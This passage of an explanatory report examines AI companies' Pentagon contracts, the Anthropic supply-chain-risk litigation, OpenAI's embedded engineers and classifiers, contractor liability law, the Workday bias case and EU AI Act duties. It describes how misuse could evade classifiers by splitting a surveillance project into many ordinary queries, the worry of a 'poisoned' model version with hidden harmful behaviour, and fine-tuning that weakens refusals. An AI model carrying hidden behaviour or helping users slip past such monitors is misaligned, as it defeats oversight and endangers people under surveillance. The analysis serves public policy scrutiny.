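The Pentagon also maintained that it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News's *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was more about who would decide how Claude could be used than about any planned use. A customer with no plans for mass surveillance loses little by promising to avoid it, unless the supplier defines "mass" more broadly than the customer does. The contract would not necessarily settle whose definition applied.

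### Who can change a model on a closed network

Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a battle. That would be alarming if it were possible. Anthropic's head of public sector work described to the federal court for the Northern District of California how new versions of Claude reach the Pentagon, and the government did not dispute the account.

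1. Anthropic trains a new model. It can't patch an installed one as a software company would, so the new model has to replace the old one completely.
2. Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
3. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it. They give it prompts that resemble its intended work, then compare its answers with baseline results and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, although it responds to feedback and requests.
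4. The Pentagon approves the model for use, or declines to.
5. Once installed, the model stays as it is. Anthropic can't reach it, alter it or shut it down, and can't read what users type into it.

The customer therefore controls every update. During the lawsuit the government stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model, and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned", with harmful behaviour hidden in it. This worry has a sound technical basis, because a model's weights are unreadable and testers find only what they think to look for. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

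But every supplier's large language model is opaque in this way, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other such model. Its remaining objection was that it distrusted the company. The Pentagon could also protect itself for a while by keeping the version it had already tested, but the military would gradually fall behind anyone using newer models.

The tests in the third step also shape Claude Gov, because the Pentagon writes them and Anthropic adjusts its models in response to the Pentagon's feedback. A version that refused too many legitimate requests would presumably do badly on the tests, but it isn't public whether one that refused too few requests would also score lower.

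The usage policy for Pentagon work is purely contractual. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it, and the arrangement that prevents the company from interfering with the military's use of Claude also prevents it from seeing that use directly. If an officer asked Claude Gov to compile files on a million Americans, the model might refuse, depending on its training. If it complied, the monitoring software would record a risk score that only the customer's side could see, and Anthropic would learn of the breach only if somebody told it.

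A developer in that position can still ask questions, but Anthropic got into trouble for doing so. One of its executives made a comment to another Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. The government presented this as questioning whether the use was proper. Lin found nothing in the record showing whether the executive was concerned about legality, morality or simply Claude's ability to do the job. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to how Claude had been used. Michael still gave the comment as one of the four reasons in his memorandum. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how the military uses their products.

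### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March. The case under the older statute, section 3252 of the military procurement code, went to Lin in San Francisco. The case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

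| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Suspends the government's measures while the case continues |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Rules for Anthropic on most claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 Act, 2–1 |

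The wording of the two statutes explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. The 2018 Act covers the same conduct by "any person", but its last phrase is "otherwise manipulate". Lin reasoned that section 3252 was about hacking and other covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on a contract term. An open restriction on a model fits more easily under "manipulate", especially if the person responsible need not be an adversary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the appeals judges for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat.

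The judges also drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Rao at the D.C. Circuit, noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin considered Claude's refusals at the CDC a problem with the commercial model that Anthropic had helped to fix. Katsas described the exchange about the military operation as a dispute over what the contract allowed, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would do what it needed. Lin saw it as a question from one employee, with no attempt to interfere.

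They also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, citing Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and the passages about the press in Michael's memorandum. She also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage when they were close to signing a new contract with Anthropic, and when several agencies soon afterwards discussed using Mythos, its newer model. The Pentagon's own rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, and that this did not violate the company's freedom of speech.

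On fair procedure, Katsas found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and given it a chance to respond. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it did not receive the determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. Lin thought a conversation beforehand could have corrected the mistaken belief that Anthropic could access installed models.

Lin had more detailed evidence about how Claude reaches the Pentagon, and her account of the technology is convincing, but that doesn't make her right about the 2018 Act, which was not before her. Judges also usually defer to the military on security, particularly in wartime. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company"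 against interfering with military procurement during a war. The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the May hearing and dissented from the September ruling.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* Morse considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it.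 Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including its work for most other federal agencies.

### The price of two limits

Anthropic kept both limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer. In the weeks before Lin's first ruling, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone. The company made this estimate in a lawsuit, but the government offered no evidence against it.

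The limits now restrain the Pentagon very little, because it can buy models from suppliers that accept other terms. Google's withdrawal from Project Maven had a similar result. Anthropic had less control than a supplier of ordinary online software, because it could not have switched off the installed copies of Claude if the Pentagon had broken the contract. Anthropic's refusal did make the Pentagon state its demand openly and defend it in court, and it kept the company's engineers from building for those two uses.

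Signing the Pentagon's terms would not have settled the whole dispute. An "all lawful uses" clause would have left Claude's trained refusals unchanged. Government lawyers also wrote that, whatever the contract allowed, Anthropic could still secretly train its own moral views into a future version. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have saved the company.

The appeals ruling could also discourage developers from building limits into their models. Katsas quoted Amodei's and Kaplan's descriptions of how they train values into Claude, and counted the resulting restrictions among the reasons the Pentagon could consider it a risk. A developer that wants military contracts now has a reason to train fewer restrictions into its models, or at least to publish less about those restrictions. It could instead build a special version with the customer, as Anthropic did with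 Claude Gov.

The change to Claude Gov's refusals is much harder to examine than the dispute. Amodei and Michael argued over autonomous weapons for three months, and their emails are now in a court record. Anthropic described the change in half a sentence of an announcement, and only the company and the agencies that tested the model can check whether it still refuses what it should.

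## OpenAI's Pentagon agreement: embedded engineers as a safeguard

Once Claude Gov was running on a Pentagon network, Anthropic could not see how officers used it or stop them. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed. OpenAI said it could enforce the same two limits, plus a third, because it would run the model itself and have its own engineers working alongside the customer. Forward-deployed engineers are usually the people most exposed to a customer's requests, and OpenAI proposed that they also help enforce limits on the customer's use.

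### The layers of protection

OpenAI set out the terms the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The terms rule out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The Pentagon may otherwise use the models for "all lawful purposes".

The models run only on cloud servers, and OpenAI won't install them on "edge" devices, such as a drone's own computer. This excludes weapons that must keep working after they lose their connection, but not weapons that stay connected. *All Lawful Use*, an Astral Codex Ten piece with anonymous contributors, points out that an AI on a server could steer a drone remotely, just as a human pilot can.

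OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack, which includes classifiers. These programs scan what goes through the model for signs of prohibited use. They can check every request, which no team of people could do, and OpenAI can update them when users find a way around them. But classifiers work best on requests that look wrong by themselves. If an analyst splits a surveillance project into a thousand ordinary questions about a thousand people, each question might pass.

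OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are supposed to supply the context that software lacks. Someone working alongside the users might learn why they are asking the model a long series of questions, or notice that an officer approves its answers without reading them. The contract gives OpenAI grounds to object and, as a last resort, to withdraw, though it can't physically prevent misuse.

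OpenAI claimed that its Pentagon agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified deployment, including Anthropic's. That is doubtful if it means more kinds of safeguards, since Claude Gov already had trained refusals, classifiers and forward-deployed engineers, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi. The difference is who controls them. Anthropic couldn't see the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring software recorded, whereas OpenAI says it will run its own classifiers and independently verify that nobody crosses its limits. If that works as described, it is a substantial improvement.

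### Where the wording depends on the Pentagon

OpenAI announced its three limits without exceptions, but the contract clauses it published contain several.

| Subject | Published wording | What the limit depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Rules that the Pentagon partly writes itself |
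| High-stakes decisions | The model will not take over those that "require approval by a human decisionmaker under the same authorities" | The same rules |
| Americans' private information | No "unconstrained monitoring", "as consistent with these authorities" | Surveillance law, and the meaning of "unconstrained" |
| Domestic law enforcement | None "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law" | Federal law on the military's role in policing |
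| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | The model "shall not be intentionally used" for it | The user's intent, and perhaps existing law |
| Purchased data about Americans (added 2 March) | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with it | The meaning of those words |

OpenAI's announcement and the contract differ most on weapons. The Pentagon decides what its rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. If it decides that a defensive system can fire without a person approving each shot, the published clause doesn't prevent OpenAI's model from directing that system. Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions stops the Pentagon from automating a social credit score only if another rule requires a person to approve the score.

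In response to the worry that the Pentagon could change its rules, OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The published wording gives this little support. Only the Pentagon's weapons directive has a full date, 25 January 2023, and it appears in a sentence about testing AI before deployment. The sentence that limits autonomous weapons refers to "Department policy" with no date. The surveillance statutes appear with the years Congress passed them, 1947 and 1978, but this almost certainly doesn't mean the parties wanted to ignore every later amendment.

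OpenAI reads its Pentagon agreement as freezing the current rules. On that reading, if the Pentagon later rewrote its directive to drop human control for a class of drones, OpenAI's model still couldn't direct them if the old directive required that control. But "applicable law" ordinarily means the law in force when someone uses the system, which would allow the model to direct the drones. A national security lawyer whom contributors to Astral Codex Ten consulted was very sceptical of OpenAI's reading. An unpublished clause might settle the matter in the company's favour, but freezing the current rules would also preserve their loopholes.

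In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the government procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) focuses more on who interprets the rules. She writes that Anthropic reportedly wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI accepted limits defined by laws and policies that the government interprets. That difference would explain why the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that sounded like those it had just rejected from Anthropic.

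### Rewritten in three days

OpenAI had negotiated the agreement between a Wednesday and a Friday, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was rushed and "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. In the days after the announcement, the rate of ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* On Monday 2 March, OpenAI published new surveillance language that it had agreed with the Pentagon. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by TechRadar, conceded that the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about legal surveillance that AI might make possible.

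The change was unusual among these cases because it tightened a constraint, and the pressure for it came from people outside the negotiation. The most important addition bans the use of commercial data about Americans for deliberate tracking. Agencies can lawfully buy this data without a warrant, so the ban goes further than the law does. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army quoted by thezvi, called it a new and needed restriction, provided the Pentagon applies it in good faith.

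Carson then played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer to show how it might fail. In US intelligence law, "surveillance" means intercepting communications, so searching data that an agency has already bought arguably doesn't count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, so a single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and booked a trip to New York might not count as either.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives the example of a US military command that bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If just 1% of those users were American, the command acquired location data on 980,000 Americans without, in its own view, targeting any of them.

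OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. Laperruque considers this a meaningful restriction but asks what would stop such an agency from having another office run its searches.

### What an embedded engineer would have to do

OpenAI has not spelled out how its staff would protect the limits, beyond saying that they provide "additional assurance". For them to stop a prohibited use, four things have to happen:

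1. An engineer or researcher sees the use.
2. They recognise it as a breach.
3. They can report it to someone at OpenAI with the power to respond.
4. The company acts.

The safeguard works only if all four steps work. If each works four times in five, independently of the others, the safeguard works about two times in five (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If OpenAI's staff see only one relevant use in ten, they can't catch more than a tenth of the breaches, however alert and brave they are.

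The hardest step is probably seeing how the system is used. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained by suing the government. Under an amendment dated 27 February, OpenAI's engineers may work in "warfighting support settings", including the headquarters that run military operations. But their stated job there is to help government employees set up and use the system, and an engineer helping one team has no particular reason to see what another is doing. Nor does a security clearance give them access to every project. The lawyer consulted for Astral Codex Ten doubted that the Pentagon would let OpenAI's people be meaningfully "in the loop" in sensitive work.

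OpenAI's best reply is that the layers work together. A classifier could flag a suspicious pattern anywhere on the system and a cleared researcher could then investigate, so detection wouldn't depend on a researcher happening to be present. This is much better than either layer alone, but it works only if the alerts reach OpenAI's staff and they are allowed to read the classified requests behind them. OpenAI has published no contract language that guarantees either.

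An embedded engineer can easily recognise a breach when someone asks the model to fly an armed drone, but it is harder when an analyst asks it to sort a million location records. That could be foreign intelligence or surveillance of Americans, depending on whose records they are and why the analyst wants them. Under the March wording, the engineer would also have to judge intent. The government may also rely on a secret legal opinion that the use is lawful, as it did for mass surveillance after 2001. Altman told employees in early March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." That is a reasonable rule for a supplier, but an engineer might well take it as advice not to ask what a search is for.

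Engineers are better placed to notice technical failures, such as a model that overstates the evidence against a suspect. An officer will usually want to hear about those, because they make the tool less effective. Reporting the officer's own project is harder. Engineers who deployed with soldiers on Maven came to identify with the unit, and OpenAI's engineers would be under the same influence. They also can't discuss classified work with colleagues who lack clearance. They could tell the cleared safety researchers, and this may be the most useful reason to involve researchers, particularly if those researchers don't answer to the people responsible for the customer's satisfaction. OpenAI hasn't described how such a report would be passed on.

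If a report does reach the top of the company, OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, though it doesn't expect this to happen. Tillipman points out that by then the use has already occurred, and that termination means withdrawing the technology entirely. The usual rules for government contract disputes may not help. Poulson lists OpenAI's 2025 award, which the February amendment extends, among the "other transaction" agreements that fall outside standard procurement regulation. Under such an agreement, OpenAI has only the remedies it negotiated. It has also seen the Pentagon declare a rival a supply chain risk for insisting on limits.

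OpenAI could respond more quietly by adjusting the safety stack so that the model refuses. It could do this quickly and without ending the relationship, which makes it the company's most credible threat. But if the safety stack blocks a lawful use, OpenAI's "full discretion" conflicts with the department's right to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and the published contract text doesn't specify which takes precedence. In his January memorandum, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Altman told employees that the arrangement depends on the quality of the product. He hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them".

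So the layers are less independent than they look. The engineers need access the Pentagon grants, and the classifiers may need a contractual right to refuse lawful requests. Both should work fairly well against accidents and junior officers who break the Pentagon's own rules, because the Pentagon wants to stop those too. They offer much less protection when the department's leadership wants a use its lawyers have approved, the case Anthropic's limit on surveillance was meant to cover.

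### What Google and xAI accepted

Bloomberg Government's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed an agreement for classified work on 27 April while some of its own researchers protested. Staff protests had ended its work on Project Maven in 2018. The new terms allow "any lawful government purpose". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept control of its own.

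Under a clause PYMNTS quotes from the same reporting, the system isn't meant for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". The clause explicitly covers target selection, which OpenAI's published wording doesn't mention. But "should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the final phrase can be read as allowing even mass surveillance under suitable supervision. Google also has no right to veto lawful government decisions, so its limits are closer to a statement of purpose than to a constraint.

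Less is known about the agreement that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reached in February. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* calls the language of Google's deal similar to that of the OpenAI and xAI deals, but OpenAI's control of its safety settings is an important difference if it holds in practice. Altman predicted that xAI would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". This is a competitor's guess, but it shows the commercial pressure he thought OpenAI was under.

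### The record by December 2026

The released contract documents contain one sign that OpenAI negotiated something extra. Its February amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", while the papers released for Google and xAI have no such section. The comparison shows very little so far, because the government blacked out the whole section and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' classified-network contracts when it published in September.

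*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of the contract included a clause seeking a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted a version with the same number. OpenAI says the released text was an early draft, that it rejected the clause and that the Pentagon removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released text was the signed contract, then hours later told the reporter to disregard that confirmation.

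If OpenAI's account is right, this is a good example of a developer protecting trained refusals in a negotiation. If not, OpenAI agreed to weaken them three weeks before telling the public that it would not supply models with their "guardrails off". Either way, the Pentagon wanted refusals to be rare, and engineers who work with it every day will hear that request often. The released wording doesn't distinguish useful refusals from needless ones.

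The contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed in 2025 also provide for the "iterative refinement" of their models. The Pentagon can share test data and briefings on its missions to guide development, and the companies forecast the risks of their own products in return. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this self-assessment is a conflict of interest and that independent assessors should forecast the risks instead. The same objection applies to embedded staff, since they work for the company that gets paid when the deployment succeeds.

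There is even less evidence about daily operation. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform on 9 February. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that the Pentagon did not approve an OpenAI product for unclassified work until 31 August, after months of security testing. The delay shows that the Pentagon can be patient about its own security, but not how the classified arrangement works.

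On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) asked for the full terms and asked whether OpenAI's were still the ones it had described in February. Outsiders can't check this, or find out how many engineers OpenAI has placed with the military, which projects those engineers can see, whether the classifiers have ever blocked a lawful request and, if so, what happened next. Some of this should stay secret, but a yearly count of blocked requests and reported breaches, checked by someone with clearance who works for neither party, would not reveal any operations.

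When the Pentagon announced the May agreements, it gave one measure of its success with AI so far: more than 1.3 million of its personnel had written tens of millions of prompts in five months. An engineer who persuaded a unit to drop a project would, if anything, reduce the number of prompts.

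## Legal responsibility for a system that buyer and developer designed together

If a system that OpenAI's engineers and the Pentagon have adjusted together injures someone, a court may have to decide whose design it was. American courts have dealt with that question for military hardware since *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. A Marine helicopter had crashed off the Virginia coast during a training exercise. According to a later appeals ruling, *Tate III v. Boeing Helicopters*, the pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he couldn't open the escape hatch under water. Boyle's father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the hatch should have opened inward, and won at trial, even though the government's contract had required a hatch that opened outward.

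The Supreme Court sent the case back with a new test, now known as the government contractor defence. A supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a defective design if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

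The reasoning starts from the government's own immunity. Nobody can sue the United States for choosing one helicopter design over another, because Congress has protected such discretionary choices. If people could sue the manufacturer over the same choice, a jury would still end up judging it, and manufacturers would raise their prices to cover the cost of liability. Suppliers have a duty to warn the government because they could otherwise keep their contracts and avoid liability by staying quiet about a danger.

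The protection is narrow. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the Supreme Court majority held that it covers a contractor only when the government directed the very thing that the suit challenges. Fluor had failed to supervise a worker at an American base in Afghanistan, who built a bomb there and killed five people. The Army had ordered Fluor to hire Afghans but also to watch them, so a soldier wounded in the bombing could sue. The majority repeated an example from *Boyle*. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer is still liable for leaving out a safety feature. The same is generally true of a stock model that the government buys as is.

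### Real exchange and rubber stamps

A contractor does not lose its defence by taking part in the design. One appeals court had previously protected contractors only if they had almost no part in the design, or had warned of the risk and proposed alternatives. The Eleventh Circuit explained in *Harduvel v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1989) that the Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Boyle* because it would discourage contractors from contributing to designs.

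Harduvel was an Air Force captain whose F-16 flew into a mountain in South Korea. His widow's experts blamed wires that had rubbed against each other until the instruments failed, and a jury awarded $3.1 million. The appeals court reversed the verdict. Air Force engineers had repeatedly reviewed the electrical system before production, and had later asked for more wiring in the batch that included Harduvel's aircraft. The court called this a "continuous back and forth" and treated the design as approved by the government.

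In *Getz v. The Boeing Co* (2011), the Ninth Circuit applied the same idea to a Chinook helicopter crash that killed eight people in Afghanistan after an engine cut out. The families argued that the engine should have restarted automatically. But the approved specification stated that the engine lacked continuous ignition, and Army engineers knew about automatic restarting and had decided against it.

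Contractors lose the defence when their exchange with the buyer did not cover the feature that failed. In the late 1960s General Dynamics designed a diving chamber for the submarine Grayback. It placed 37 employees in the Navy's shipyard, where they produced 71 pages of drawings, and a government employee signed every drawing in a box marked "approved". The Navy then used the chamber for 13 years without an accident. In 1982 five divers died when a vacuum formed inside, because they had no way to see that an air valve was only partly open. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp* (1989), the Fifth Circuit upheld a judgment against the company, which the trial court had found 80% at fault. The Navy had never carried out a formal safety review. The company's engineers worked on the customer's site, much as forward-deployed engineers do, but that did not make their design choices the Navy's.

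Even a thorough review may miss the part at issue in a lawsuit. In the Ninth Circuit's *Snell v. Bell Helicopter Textron Inc.* (1997), government specialists had gone through a helicopter's specification line by line. The families of three people killed in a crash blamed the drive shaft and its mounts, and a Bell official testified that nobody had discussed the mounts with the government. The court sent the case back for trial. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2010) denied immunity to a company that had filled holes near New Orleans levees before they failed. Army engineers had sent the company's plans back and forth with comments but had considered only the cost of the filling material.

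### A model revised every few weeks

The judges who developed this test had hatches and wiring in mind, so applying it to a language model takes some guesswork.

Approval is the hardest condition to meet for trained behaviour. A contract for a model tends to specify results, such as an accuracy score or the "minimal refusal rates" in the Pentagon's disputed clause with OpenAI. The Ninth Circuit noted in the Chinook case that a specification that only sets a level of performance doesn't qualify. An official also can't inspect a model's weights the way an engineer inspects a drawing. The Maven Smart System's 90-day cycle involves a lot of back and forth, but it starts from goals instead of fixed requirements, rather like ordering an air conditioner by its cooling capacity. By contrast, an official who examined a prompt, filter or permission and chose to allow it has approved that feature in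 the sense the courts require.

Judging whether a model conformed to its specification requires knowing which version was running, because a version approved in March may have been replaced by April. *Harduvel* distinguishes a flaw inherent in an approved design, which the government contractor defence covers, from shoddy work on a single aircraft, which it does not. By that logic, the rate at which a model normally mislabels vehicles is part of the approved design. But if retraining weakened refusals that the specification required, the new version no longer conforms. Proving that requires a specification that names the test and the number of runs.

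Long use also counts as evidence of conformity, according to the Fifth Circuit's decision in *Kerstetter v. Pacific Scientific Company* (2000). That makes sense for a harness that stays the same for years, but when a model changes monthly, a year without problems is mostly evidence about versions no longer in use.

The duty to warn covers only dangers that the supplier actually knew about. In Kerstetter, a Navy instructor died after his harness released itself in flight. The Navy had known about such releases for ten years, so the manufacturers had nothing new to tell it. When engineers and officers work in the same room, each side can easily claim that the other already knew. The actual-knowledge requirement also gives developers little reason to look for dangers, since a developer that never tests refusals after retraining never learns of a danger it would have to report. The Ninth Circuit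 left open whether a manufacturer must report defects it discovers after delivery, a question that would come up constantly with a new delivery every few weeks.

A successful defence often leaves the injured person unable to recover damages from either party, because the government has its own immunity. Service members and their families receive military benefits instead, as the court in *Harduvel* pointed out, but civilians near a wrongly chosen target do not.

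### Workday as its customers' agent

Commercial suppliers can't invoke the government's immunity, and a customer's involvement may make them easier to sue. Workday sells software that employers use to recruit and manage staff. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and never got one. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants because of race, age and disability.

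Workday had neither employed the plaintiff nor refused to employ him. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing suggested that it recruited candidates. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) cites the federal discrimination statutes that define an employer to include its agents. Lin distinguished this delegation from the use of software that mechanically applies criteria an employer has set.

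The case has moved slowly since then. On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants to join the age claim together, a group that might include millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). HR Dive reports that Workday argued in January that the age-discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants sue over a practice that is neutral as written but harms older people more. By June Lin had refused to dismiss the discrimination claims, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse a wider class action, and she will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).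 No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone or that Workday was an agent.

Workday's defence relies heavily on joint configuration. The company argues that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could judge agency only one job at a time. If Lin agrees, a supplier that adapts its product closely to each customer would be harder to sue as a group, and few rejected applicants can afford to sue alone. The argument has some merit, because a feature that one employer uses to sort applications may reject people automatically at another. But an employer's settings don't fully determine what a model does. If the same trained model ranks older applicants lower at a hundred companies, those applicants have a common complaint against the supplier.

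Workday also says that applicants describe the same rejections and unanswered applications from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This makes a rejection alone weaker evidence that the feature was involved. Applicants also have little way to find out, since only Workday and its customers could have a record of which feature scored which applicant.

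### When a European customer becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act of 2024 assigns responsibility in advance. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market is its provider, and carries most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, documentation and a design that allows human oversight. A business that uses the system is a deployer and has fewer duties. Under Article 25, a deployer or another third party takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

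- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The original developer then stops being the provider of that particular system. The developer must still give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the developer had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

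A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and if it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A developer that documents in advance how it will retrain a hiring tool, and within what limits, can therefore retrain it without repeating the assessment. This is a sensible way to regulate a system that changes every week, provided the plan is specific, because a plan that allowed "improvements requested by the customer" would cover almost any change.

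Article 25 works best when a finished product passes from one company to another. It is harder to apply when the developer's engineer changes the system at the customer's site because the customer's manager asked for it. Article 25 holds whoever carries out the modification responsible, and each company could then plausibly say that the other did.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring, but a late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for those uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Most systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so companies have a reason to describe every change as small.

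Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models underneath these systems. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission describes the threshold as indicative.

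Hardly any customer will reach that computing-power threshold. Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a customer training all its weights would need roughly 5 trillion more. By comparison, 5,000 training examples of 500 tokens each would total 2.5 million tokens, about one two-millionth of that amount. Yet in Guo, Chen and colleagues' experiment, training on 5,000 harmless examples seriously weakened this model's refusals. Computing power is convenient because companies can measure it, but it is a poor guide to whether a modification has weakened refusals. The developer of the original model remains responsible for that model, and Article 25 can still apply to the system built on it, however much computing power the modification used.

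The Act does not cover systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Poland's copy of the Maven software therefore falls outside the Act as long as only the armed forces use it, and only for those purposes. If a civilian police force began using it, the exclusion would not apply to that use.

### Updates and the new Product Liability Directive

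The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation for damage caused by a defective product, and it explicitly covers software. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Showing that a company was the provider under the AI Act isn't enough to claim compensation.

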